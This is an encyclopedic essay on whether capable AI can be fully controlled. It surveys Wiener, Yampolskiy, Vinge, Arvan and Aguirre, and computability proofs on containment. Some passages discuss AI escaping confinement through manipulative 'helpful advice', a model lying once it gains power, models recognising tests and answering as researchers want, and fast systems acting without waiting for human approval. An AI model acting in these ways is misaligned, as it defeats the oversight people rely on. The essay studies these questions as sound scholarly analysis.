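# Unforeseen Solutions and the Limits of Control over AI

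## The argument, its premises and its terms

According to the argument from unforeseen solutions, people cannot have the full benefit of capable artificial intelligence (AI) and also keep full control over it. AI systems are useful partly because they find solutions their users had not considered, and users cannot say beforehand that such solutions are harmless. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early version of the argument in 1960. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, defended a much stronger version in papers from 2019 and 2020. Critics reject both versions but disagree about which step fails.

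The usual example of an unforeseen solution comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought move 37 of the second game was a mistake because it was so odd. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000 in its account of the match. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the figure came from the program's own calculations.

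AlphaGo could produce such a figure because of how its engineers had trained it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples: a "policy network" that selects the next move and a "value network" that predicts the winner. The engineers first gave the system thousands of expert games to learn how people play, then had it play against versions of itself, strengthening whatever won. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that the policy network narrowed the search to promising moves during play. So although no engineer had written move 37 into the program, it could rate such a move as very unlikely for a human and still likely to win.

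A rare move is a solution only if it works. Hassabis similarly pointed out that a move counts as creative only if it works, since anyone can play an original move by playing at random. Humans also find such moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same 1-in-10,000 rating, and it won him that game.

### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People value capable AI systems for solutions that they could not have found themselves.
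2. Users cannot anticipate those solutions.
3. If nobody has anticipated a solution, nobody can rule out in advance that it will do harm.
4. Full control over a system requires ruling out harm in advance.
5. Therefore nobody can have both full control over a capable AI system and its full benefit.

There is good support for premise 1. After the match, Google said it hoped similar technology would find solutions in other fields that people do not see, and Hassabis counts a new method of multiplying matrices, found by DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, as a later "Move 37 moment". But people also want AI to do a great deal of routine work that they could do themselves more slowly. A safeguard that removed every surprise would not affect that part of the benefit, so the conclusion is only about the *full* benefit.

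Premise 2 looks true by definition, since a user who could anticipate a solution would not need a machine to find it. But a user who cannot find a solution may still be able to judge it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have composed. Move 37 is a reason not to rely too heavily on this ability, because the commentators saw the move and still misjudged it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, where "in advance" could mean either before the system starts its search or before anyone acts on what the search has found. An engineer who cannot list a program's answers beforehand may still be able to inspect each answer before using it. People can also rule out a class of harms without predicting any specific action. For example, everyone at AlphaGo's match in Seoul knew that its next output would be a point on a Go board, even though no one expected move 37.

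Premise 4 is a matter of definition. *Full control* means the ability to guarantee in advance that a system will do nothing its users would reject, and anything less is *partial control*. Anyone who objects to premise 4 is disputing whether full control is necessary. The conclusion does not cover how likely harm is or how much benefit people would give up for a given degree of control.

### Four things one might predict

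People who call an AI system unpredictable may be referring to its exact actions, the result it will reach, whether it will stay within a stated limit, or how capable its successor will be.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known. A system can be unpredictable in this sense even if statistical forecasts of its actions beat chance. The paper's examples are Deep Blue in chess, IBM's Watson in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo. Their developers could predict only that each program would try to win, not what it would do at each turn.

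DeepMind was certain of AlphaGo's goal but less certain that the program would achieve it. Google wrote that the 4–1 score surprised everyone, itself included. Even a correct forecast of the result may miss what happens on the way. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. He gives no count or measure for "majority", but the underlying worry is sound, because people can correctly predict that a program will win without knowing what it will do to win.

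A stated limit is a condition that every action must meet, such as "the program never makes an illegal move". One can be sure that a program meets this condition without predicting any of its moves. This is easy for the simplest programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that engineers can check the source code of a fixed tic-tac-toe program and that such a program is controllable in every sense.

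Predicting what the next system will be able to do means forecasting the progress of a whole field, and forecasts about Go were poor. When Google announced AlphaGo in January 2016, experts had been predicting that it would take at least ten more years for a computer to beat an elite professional, but AlphaGo did so two months later. Such mistakes matter for control because a safeguard that suits one program may not suit the next.

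These distinctions reveal a shift in the argument. Premise 2 is about the system's exact actions, but full control is a limit on those actions, which requires that the system do nothing its users would reject. The argument succeeds only if people who cannot predict the actions also cannot guarantee that limit. In Go, people can guarantee that a system will make only legal moves without knowing which moves it will make. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the rules of Go fit on a page, whereas nobody has written down everything that people would reject. A guarantee can cover only what is in the *specification*, the written or formal statement of what a system should achieve and avoid, and an unforeseen solution may cause harm that the specification does not cover.

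### Four kinds of control

"Control" has several meanings too. Yampolskiy separates four, using a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Under *aligned* control the system infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom, and the car pulls over at the first rest stop.
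- Under *delegated* control the system does not wait for a command. The car stops at the gym, because the system's assessment is that the passenger could use a workout.

Each successive option on the list replaces more of the passenger's judgment with the machine's. Yampolskiy argues that none of the options is satisfactory. People make mistakes, and a machine that obeys them exactly will carry out those mistakes. If it overrides them, they are no longer in control. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version for a general audience in Daily Philosophy, describes implicit and aligned control as compromises that trade control against safety and guarantee neither.

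The car example also shows that prediction is not enough for full control. Under explicit control, the passenger can predict exactly what the car will do, but the car may still carry out a reasonable request in a way the passenger would reject, such as by stopping abruptly on a highway.

Yampolskiy has a separate argument that explicit control is impossible, modelled on the liar paradox. A machine given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can comply with every sentence that has the form of an order, but it is a weak argument that AI can't be controlled in the ways that matter. A self-driving car that ignored the contradictory order and drove on safely would have done nothing its passenger had reason to reject.

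His case against settling for partial control is more serious, but it depends on the kind of system. He deliberately studies the worst case, a *superintelligence* (an AI system that outperforms every human at nearly all mental tasks) that can also improve itself repeatedly. Where the survival of humanity is at stake, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". He thinks people can hope for "Safer AI" at best, and that this is not good enough. He leaves average and easy cases to future work, so his verdict on partial control does not automatically apply to a system whose worst failure would be harmful but survivable.

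### From Lovelace to Samuel

The dispute goes back at least to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. In a passage reproduced in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations Ada Lovelace*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and that its role was to make available what they already knew. If that were true of all machines, premise 1 would be false, because no machine would ever supply a solution that its users lacked.

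In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) considered what he thought was a better variant of Lovelace's objection, the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he calculated in a hurry and took risks. But he thought the objection rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. Working out consequences takes effort, and the result can surprise even the person who supplied the premises.

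This alone is not enough to support premise 2, because more careful calculation would have prevented Turing's surprises, while premise 2 concerns solutions that users *cannot* anticipate. Another of his examples comes closer. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The program was not intelligent, so a machine does not have to be cleverer than the people watching it to be unpredictable from its replies. Someone who had the program's text, however, could have worked out the answer.

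Turing also wondered whether a machine could do more than return what people put into it. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away. He compared a few minds, in which one idea leads to a whole theory, to a larger pile in which the disturbance grows. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" in the same sense, and conceded that the comparison did not prove it could.

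In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected outright the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighing factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, and it revised the weights by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, with tactics that Wiener said "may be quite unforeseen". He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

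Wiener worried most that people would understand their machines too late. He allowed that they may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build sooner or later, but understanding that comes after the machine has acted is of no use. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He compared the machine's owner to a slaveholder, who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and wrote, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." That sentence is very nearly the conclusion of the whole argument. Yampolskiy turned Wiener's difficulty about time into an impossibility in principle,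 which is a far larger claim and needs a different kind of support.

Newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

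Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was right that a machine's behavior comes from its program and data, but Wiener was concerned with what the programmer knows about that behavior beforehand. As Turing had already explained, what a machine does may follow by rule from the programmer's intentions even if the programmer never worked it out. Samuel's own program had learned to play better checkers than he did.

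### Where later views divide

Later writers have mostly accepted premise 1 and argued about the rest. Some defend premise 2 by claiming that users cannot predict a system more capable than themselves, and Yampolskiy offers a short proof of this for superintelligence. Others support premise 3 with the theory of computation. Their argument does not depend on anyone's intelligence, since no general method can determine what every program will do, even given the program's full text. Those who compare AI with nuclear technology support the conclusion directly, arguing that some technologies bring harms along with their benefits whether or not anyone foresees the harms.

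Those who think a system's results can be predicted even when its actions cannot accept premise 2 but deny premise 3. They think that knowing a system's goal and design can justify confidence in the result. Advocates of feedback and experience can accept all five steps, but they deny that anyone needs full control, since people manage other technologies with partial control and correct them as they go. Those who want to build predictable AI deny that the most useful systems must be the ones nobody can vouch for. They think designers can hold a system to limits proved or tested beforehand and still get most of what people wanted from it.

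## The view that a more capable system cannot be predicted by its users

AlphaGo's move 37 is evidence that a capable system can surprise its users, but one case cannot prove that every capable system must. Some writers make the stronger claim that capability itself makes a system unpredictable, so no amount of study would let people foresee what a system more intelligent than themselves will do. If they are right, premise 2 of the argument holds for every such system.

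### Vinge's wall across the future

The claim began as a problem in fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it. *Vinge law*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, quotes Campbell's letter as Vinge remembered it: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to agree. He wrote that a bright person like Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog never could, and that people would be in the dog's position when trying to predict what a more capable mind would do.

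In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines or enhanced humans of greater than human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030, and then to create still more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. With enough time, a person could in principle follow a weakly superhuman mind, but more time would not help them follow a strongly superhuman one, just as it would not help a dog follow a person.

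Vinge's forecast was about the course of history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied its lesson to individual minds. He argued that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be as smart as the character to know exactly what the character would think. Similarly, he argued, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play chess equally well by making the predicted move.

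### Yampolskiy's proof

In his 2019 paper, Yampolskiy extended the chess example to all decisions. In his proof, he assumes the opposite of his conclusion and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Then that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
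4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The steps of this argument work well in chess. The predictor has the same board and legal moves as the machine, and playing well consists only of choosing moves. Someone who foresaw all of Deep Blue's moves within the time allowed would play at its strength.

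In other cases, the third step can fail because extra information or time lets someone match the decisions of a cleverer mind. An examiner with an answer key can predict almost everything a brilliant student will write, even if the examiner couldn't work out a single answer. Yudkowsky points out that fiction writers can partly get around Vinge's rule by choosing only puzzles that their character can solve, or by planting the needed tool in an earlier chapter. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

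A defender of the proof can exclude these cases by limiting the predictor to the information and time that the system has. The proof then holds, but it no longer covers the people whose predictions matter most, the engineers who may have the system's program, records of its past behavior, and weeks to study them.

A person who had the program could even predict the system exactly. A neural network's output comes from a very long series of arithmetic operations, and a patient clerk could carry them out on paper without understanding any of them. The clerk would reach the same decisions as the system, yet few people would call the clerk as smart as the system. The real obstacle to prediction is time, because the clerk would finish long after the system had acted. Wiener had already explained why understanding that comes too late is useless.

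A person can predict an AI system's output by first running a copy of it with the same inputs and the same random numbers, if it uses any, because the copy will produce the same output. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's definition, which compares a superintelligence with people, not with people who have a copy of it.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay skeptical of attempts to predict AI systems from their inner workings, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment where it will act. That environment can be hard to reproduce. Testers can recreate a Go board and an opponent's moves as often as they like, but they can't copy a stock market, where a trading system's actions affect other traders, whose reactions affect its next decision. Even a perfect rehearsal would only show what the system does, and the user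 would still have to judge whether that was harmful.

Using a different AI system as the predictor leads to another problem. If the predictor is less intelligent than its target, Yampolskiy's reasoning applies to it too, since he holds that no lower intelligence can accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. If it is as intelligent as its target, people cannot predict the predictor, but they would only need good grounds for believing its reports.

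### How much is still predictable

Even if every step of the proof holds, it shows only that a person's prediction will differ from the system's decision in at least one situation. A person could correctly predict all but one of a million decisions without contradicting the proof. That one error could be disastrous, but the proof gives no reason to expect errors to occur on the dangerous decisions.

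Yampolskiy allows that some useful prediction is possible, such as statistical forecasts that beat chance. He proposes to measure unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

He offers no measurements to support this rule, and simple cases count against it. Turing's Manchester program was unpredictable from its replies, though it was not intelligent. A superintelligence that played tic-tac-toe strictly by the rules would surprise almost no one. Predictability seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the gap in intelligence.

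Yampolskiy also quotes critics who thought Vinge had overstated his case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some respects as economic theory predicts. He added that people might foresee the future in more detail by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. These are fair answers to the claim that nobody can know anything about the future after superintelligence, but they would not help a hospital decide whether to let a system change prescriptions. Bostrom's point about values also assumes that the creators can give a machine the values they intend, which is much of what is in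 dispute.

Yampolskiy hopes for safer, though never perfectly safe, AI because "we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design". In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he also concedes that controlling deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, is a much easier problem and solvable in theory.

The 2022 paper repeats Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": mathematically proven to be impossible from stated assumptions, and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to prove impossibility in the first sense. He comes close for the claim that no unaided person can foresee every decision of a superintelligence. But to show that AI can never be perfectly safe, he also needs the premise that safety requires foreseeing every decision, which the 2019 proof does not contain.

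### Options nobody has thought of

A better argument for premise 2 starts from the options a system has. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, calls a system *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain when people cannot effectively imagine or search the options open to it. The system only needs one good option that people missed, so it does not have to outthink them at every step.

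According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an AI system that is less competent than a human overall could still be unpredictable if it searched a part of the option space that people handle badly. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. This extends the argument to systems far short of superintelligence, but it also weakens the idea that unpredictability comes from superior capability.

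Tic-tac-toe is an exception, because people can search all of its options. But any game-playing machine is also a physical object in a room with people. *Real is rich* lists things a player in a real chess game could do besides moving a piece by the rules, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, drugging the opponent, or switching pieces when nobody is looking. The spectators in Seoul could be sure that AlphaGo's next output would be a point on the board partly because of the rules of Go and partly because of how its engineers had connected it to the world.

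*Strong uncontainability* is a harder case in which people would fail to recognize a solution even after seeing it. Someone from the tenth century, asked how to cool a house, might suggest building it in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. The same person could look at an exact blueprint of an air conditioner and have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. If a superintelligence used facts that people do not know, inspecting its proposals before acting on them might not reveal what they would do. That would support premise 3 as well as premise 2.

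How often a more capable system would find solutions its users did not foresee depends on how well people understand the domain. Human psychology is worrying because it is complicated and people have often been surprised by new ways to exploit it. Chemistry is more reassuring because people know its rules well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Those who expect strong uncontainability answer that no earlier century knew the true laws of the universe, so it would be odd if ours were the first.

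In *davidmanheim's shortform*, the AI policy researcher David Manheim points out that superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can mostly follow what AlphaZero is doing. He is unsure whether move 37 was beyond human understanding or was a new style that Go players could learn. The air conditioner example suggests that learning is often possible, since a patient teacher could have given the tenth-century observer the missing facts. It is an open question whether there are useful solutions that no teacher could explain to any human, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

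### Harari's coffee machine

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes unpredictability part of the meaning of "AI". In an interview with the magazine *Noema*, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he said, "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI." Harari (2025) later illustrated the point with a coffee machine in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk in Beijing. A machine that makes an espresso by a fixed procedure when someone presses a button is automation, he said, because it has learned nothing and created nothing. It becomes AI if it watches a customer for weeks, predicts that the customer would like an espresso, and makes one before anyone presses the button. It is "really an AI" if it invents a new drink the next day. Harari concluded that AI is an alien agent and "therefore unpredictable and untrustworthy".

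A definition cannot settle how much unpredictability people must accept. If only unpredictable machines count as AI, then AI is unpredictable by definition, and the useful question is which tasks require such machines. Harari would have to call Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program automation, although Yampolskiy counts it as AI. Even the inventive coffee machine is partly predictable, since its owner cannot say what tomorrow's drink will be but can be sure that it will contain only what is in the tanks.

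Harari answers that a machine that can learn and change by itself may change radically, whatever its designers intended. This is a good objection to limits the machine could learn to get around, such as a trained preference, but a poor one to limits that learning can't affect. For example, a coffee machine can't learn to serve bleach if there is none in its tanks.

Harari's example from social media is stronger than his definition. Companies set their recommendation algorithms to increase user engagement. According to Harari, the algorithms did so by spreading hate, fear and greed, although nobody had instructed them to. The companies got the result they wanted, along with a harm they had not considered. But Harari calls these algorithms "extremely primitive", so the case is poor evidence that systems become harder to predict as they become more capable.

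He ended the Beijing talk by saying that humans can control AI together, provided that they learn to trust one another before they build superintelligence. At Davos in January 2026, he still insisted that AI is an agent and not a tool, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

### Arvan's argument from testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, bases his argument on the limits of evidence, not the limits of human intelligence. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) begins with chess, which has only 64 squares but allows more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are far more complex. By Arvan's figures, ChatGPT has around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion adjustable parameters. Users can give it any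 prompt, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the situations it might encounter.

Suppose a system gives acceptable outputs on the tested inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*. For any untested input and any output, however harmful, some mathematical function matches the system on every test and gives that output on the untested input. The test results alone cannot rule out that the system has learned this function. Arvan calls the number of possible prompts "uncountably large", which is mathematically too strong for written prompts of finite length, but his argument depends only on some inputs remaining untested.

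Arvan asks readers to compare two functions. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Until then, all evidence fitted both equally well. The date has now passed, which rules out the second function, but endlessly many others with later dates remain. Arvan adds that no safety test has ever given a language model real power over humanity, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations to the situation that worries them most.

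The problem with the argument is that it applies to everything people know from experience. Every sunrise so far fits the rule that the sun rises daily, but also the rule that it does so only until next Tuesday. Similarly, a surgeon who has practiced honestly for thirty years might still accept the right bribe. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, and nobody concludes from it that surgeons' records are worthless. People expect simpler patterns to continue, and they have other evidence about how surgeons and planets work.

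Training experiments give some reason to think that the same holds for neural networks. In one video game, the coin that a program was supposed to collect always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. When the coin was placed at random in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the program learned to seek it, even though infinitely many strange rules would also have fitted those rounds. The number of bad rules that fit the training data is therefore not a measure of how likely a system is to learn one.

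Arvan concludes that developers can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only the way societies get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But deterrence works only if people can predict from experience how an agent will respond to punishment. If finite evidence could never support such predictions, his remedy would fail along with safety testing.

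Tests of AI still deserve less trust than a surgeon's record, for two reasons. Harari points out that people have thousands of years of experience with human psychology and almost none with AI. Arvan argues that language models can tell when researchers are testing them and give the answers the researchers want. A bridge does not change its behavior during an inspection. The second problem is more serious than the infinity of functions, because it gives a specific reason to expect a system to behave differently after the tests. Unlike the problem of induction, it may have a remedy, since researchers can try to design tests that a system cannot recognize.

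### Aguirre's slow overseer

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, doubts that people could keep up even with a cooperative system. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements of "meaningful human control":

- *Comprehensibility*: people can understand what the system is doing and why.
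- *Goal modification*: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- *Behavioral boundaries*: they can set limits on what it may do.
- *Decision override*: they can reverse or forbid a particular decision.
- *Emergency shutdown*: they can turn it off.

He then asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes how well-meaning staff then find ways to bypass the executive, because the company cannot run if it has to wait. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

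In *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast, Aguirre said people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. Control could fail even if the system were loyal. He imagined being told to invent a fusion reactor while working a thousand times faster than his supervisor. He would want to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but a one-minute wait for the answer would feel like more than 16 hours to him, so he would probably decide for himself. He called autonomy and control "almost antithetical", since autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input and control requires that input.

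The supervisor might be able to understand any one of 20,000 decisions and still not have time to read them all. The argument therefore does not depend on any single decision being hard to predict, and it supports the conclusion about control even if Yampolskiy's proof fails.

But slowness affects some of the five requirements more than others. Comprehension takes the overseer time, and an override works only if the overseer learns of a decision before it takes effect. Boundaries are less affected because engineers can set them before the system starts. An off switch also works however fast the system runs, as long as someone notices in time that there is a reason to press it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that control can be effective without manual approval of every action. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can do part of the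 overseer's work. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current faster than any electrician could. However, the paper warns that an organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions whether being in control of something means dictating what it does. A schoolteacher can be in control of a class without predicting or approving everything the children do. The paper adds that people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, which suggests that intelligence is only part of the problem.

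A teacher, however, understands more than the pupils do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of legitimate authority assume, without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have similar cognitive abilities. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, for instance, citizens can contest their rulers only if they can tell when an interference is arbitrary. People who set permissions for a superintelligence would likewise have to know which permissions were dangerous.

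Aguirre also expects the system to resist. He regards control as inherently adversarial, so an overseer's limits would have to hold against something faster and more strategic than the overseer. Vinge had made a similar case in 1993 against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or binding them with rules. Vinge imagined a captive that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. In each minute of their time, it would have almost two years to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favor. Aguirre is slightly less pessimistic in theory. He allows that people might keep control of formally verified systems if they extended the systems' capabilities gradually,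 but he thinks this would require companies to almost completely reverse how they now develop AI.

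## The view that the theory of computation rules out a guarantee

The argument from the theory of computation starts from questions about programs that no method can answer correctly every time. If "Will this program do harm?" is such a question, premise 3 seems to follow, because no method could reliably rule out harm in advance. Unlike most of the arguments so far, this one does not rely on a gap between a system and the people who oversee it, which a cleverer or faster overseer would narrow.

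### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten will finish. A program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture will finish only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it finishes can be as hard as settling the conjecture.

In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. This task is called the *halting problem*. A common version of the proof runs as follows.

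1. Suppose someone has written a perfect halting-checker. Given the text of any program and an input, it always reports correctly whether the program will finish on that input.
2. Use the checker to write a contrary program. Given the text of any program, the contrary program runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. It then does the opposite, looping forever if the report is "finishes" and stopping if the report is "runs forever".
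3. Give the contrary program its own text. If the checker reports that it will finish, it loops forever. If the checker reports that it will run forever, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect halting-checker exists.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* when no single program can answer it correctly for every case. Particular cases may still be easy, such as the countdown, which clearly finishes.

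### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's result to show that harm is undecidable too.

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and any input, it always reports correctly whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program, and any input to it, for which you would like to know whether the program finishes.
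3. Write an agent that first runs this program in isolation, where it can affect nobody. If the program finishes, the agent then does something that harms people.
4. The agent does harm if the program finishes, and only then.
5. So the harm-checker's report on the agent also reveals whether the program finishes. Since this works for any program, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

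The agent in this proof need not be intelligent and could be a program a few lines long. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the "containment problem", which is to block a superintelligence whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. They think people could at best make the checker's error rate very small, but not zero.

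The same result holds for behaviors other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every *non-trivial* question about what programs compute is undecidable, where non-trivial means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The proof is much the same, with another behavior in place of the harmful act. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, but safety depends on what a system does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives an example of a question about text that is easy to check, namely whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

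### One checker for all programs, or a proof about one

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

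A pocket calculator is a more useful example because few users can predict the product of two eight-digit numbers, yet engineers can prove that a multiplying circuit gives the correct product for every pair of numbers it accepts. They need only a circuit whose steps they can follow, not a method that works for every possible circuit. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip was found to make rare division errors that ordinary testing had missed, and chip makers went on to use formal proofs much more widely for arithmetic.

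Alfonseca and colleagues tried to show how hard particular cases can be with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, nobody had established whether about 40 of the five-state programs ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled them all with a computer-checked proof, using different methods for different groups of programs. The proof confirmed that the longest-running five-state program that stops runs for 47,176,870 steps. But the same community found six-state programs whose halting depended on number-theory problems that nobody then knew how to solve. So combining methods can prove much more about particular programs than any one method can, but even very small programs can be beyond the methods available.

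Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for such programs. CSER replies that designers could build a very capable AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

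Running arbitrary programs does not necessarily rule out a guarantee either. A web browser runs whatever script a page sends, and its designers cannot tell whether every such script will finish. They can still try to prove that no script reads the user's files, because every request for a file goes through code they wrote. Specifying what a superintelligence must not do is much harder than listing a user's files, and CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk". But these difficulties come from the specification and the size of the program, not from Turing's theorem.

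### Machines that must stop

The proofs also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with finite memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so someone who watched long enough could always tell whether it would stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that this is little help in practice, because even one megabit of memory, tiny by modern standards, has 2^1,000,000 possible states.

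They think the design of the system offers more hope. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a tester could in theory try them all. A chatbot also finishes, because engineers cap the number of steps. But if a programmer puts the chatbot in an open-ended loop to make an agent, nothing ensures the agent will stop.

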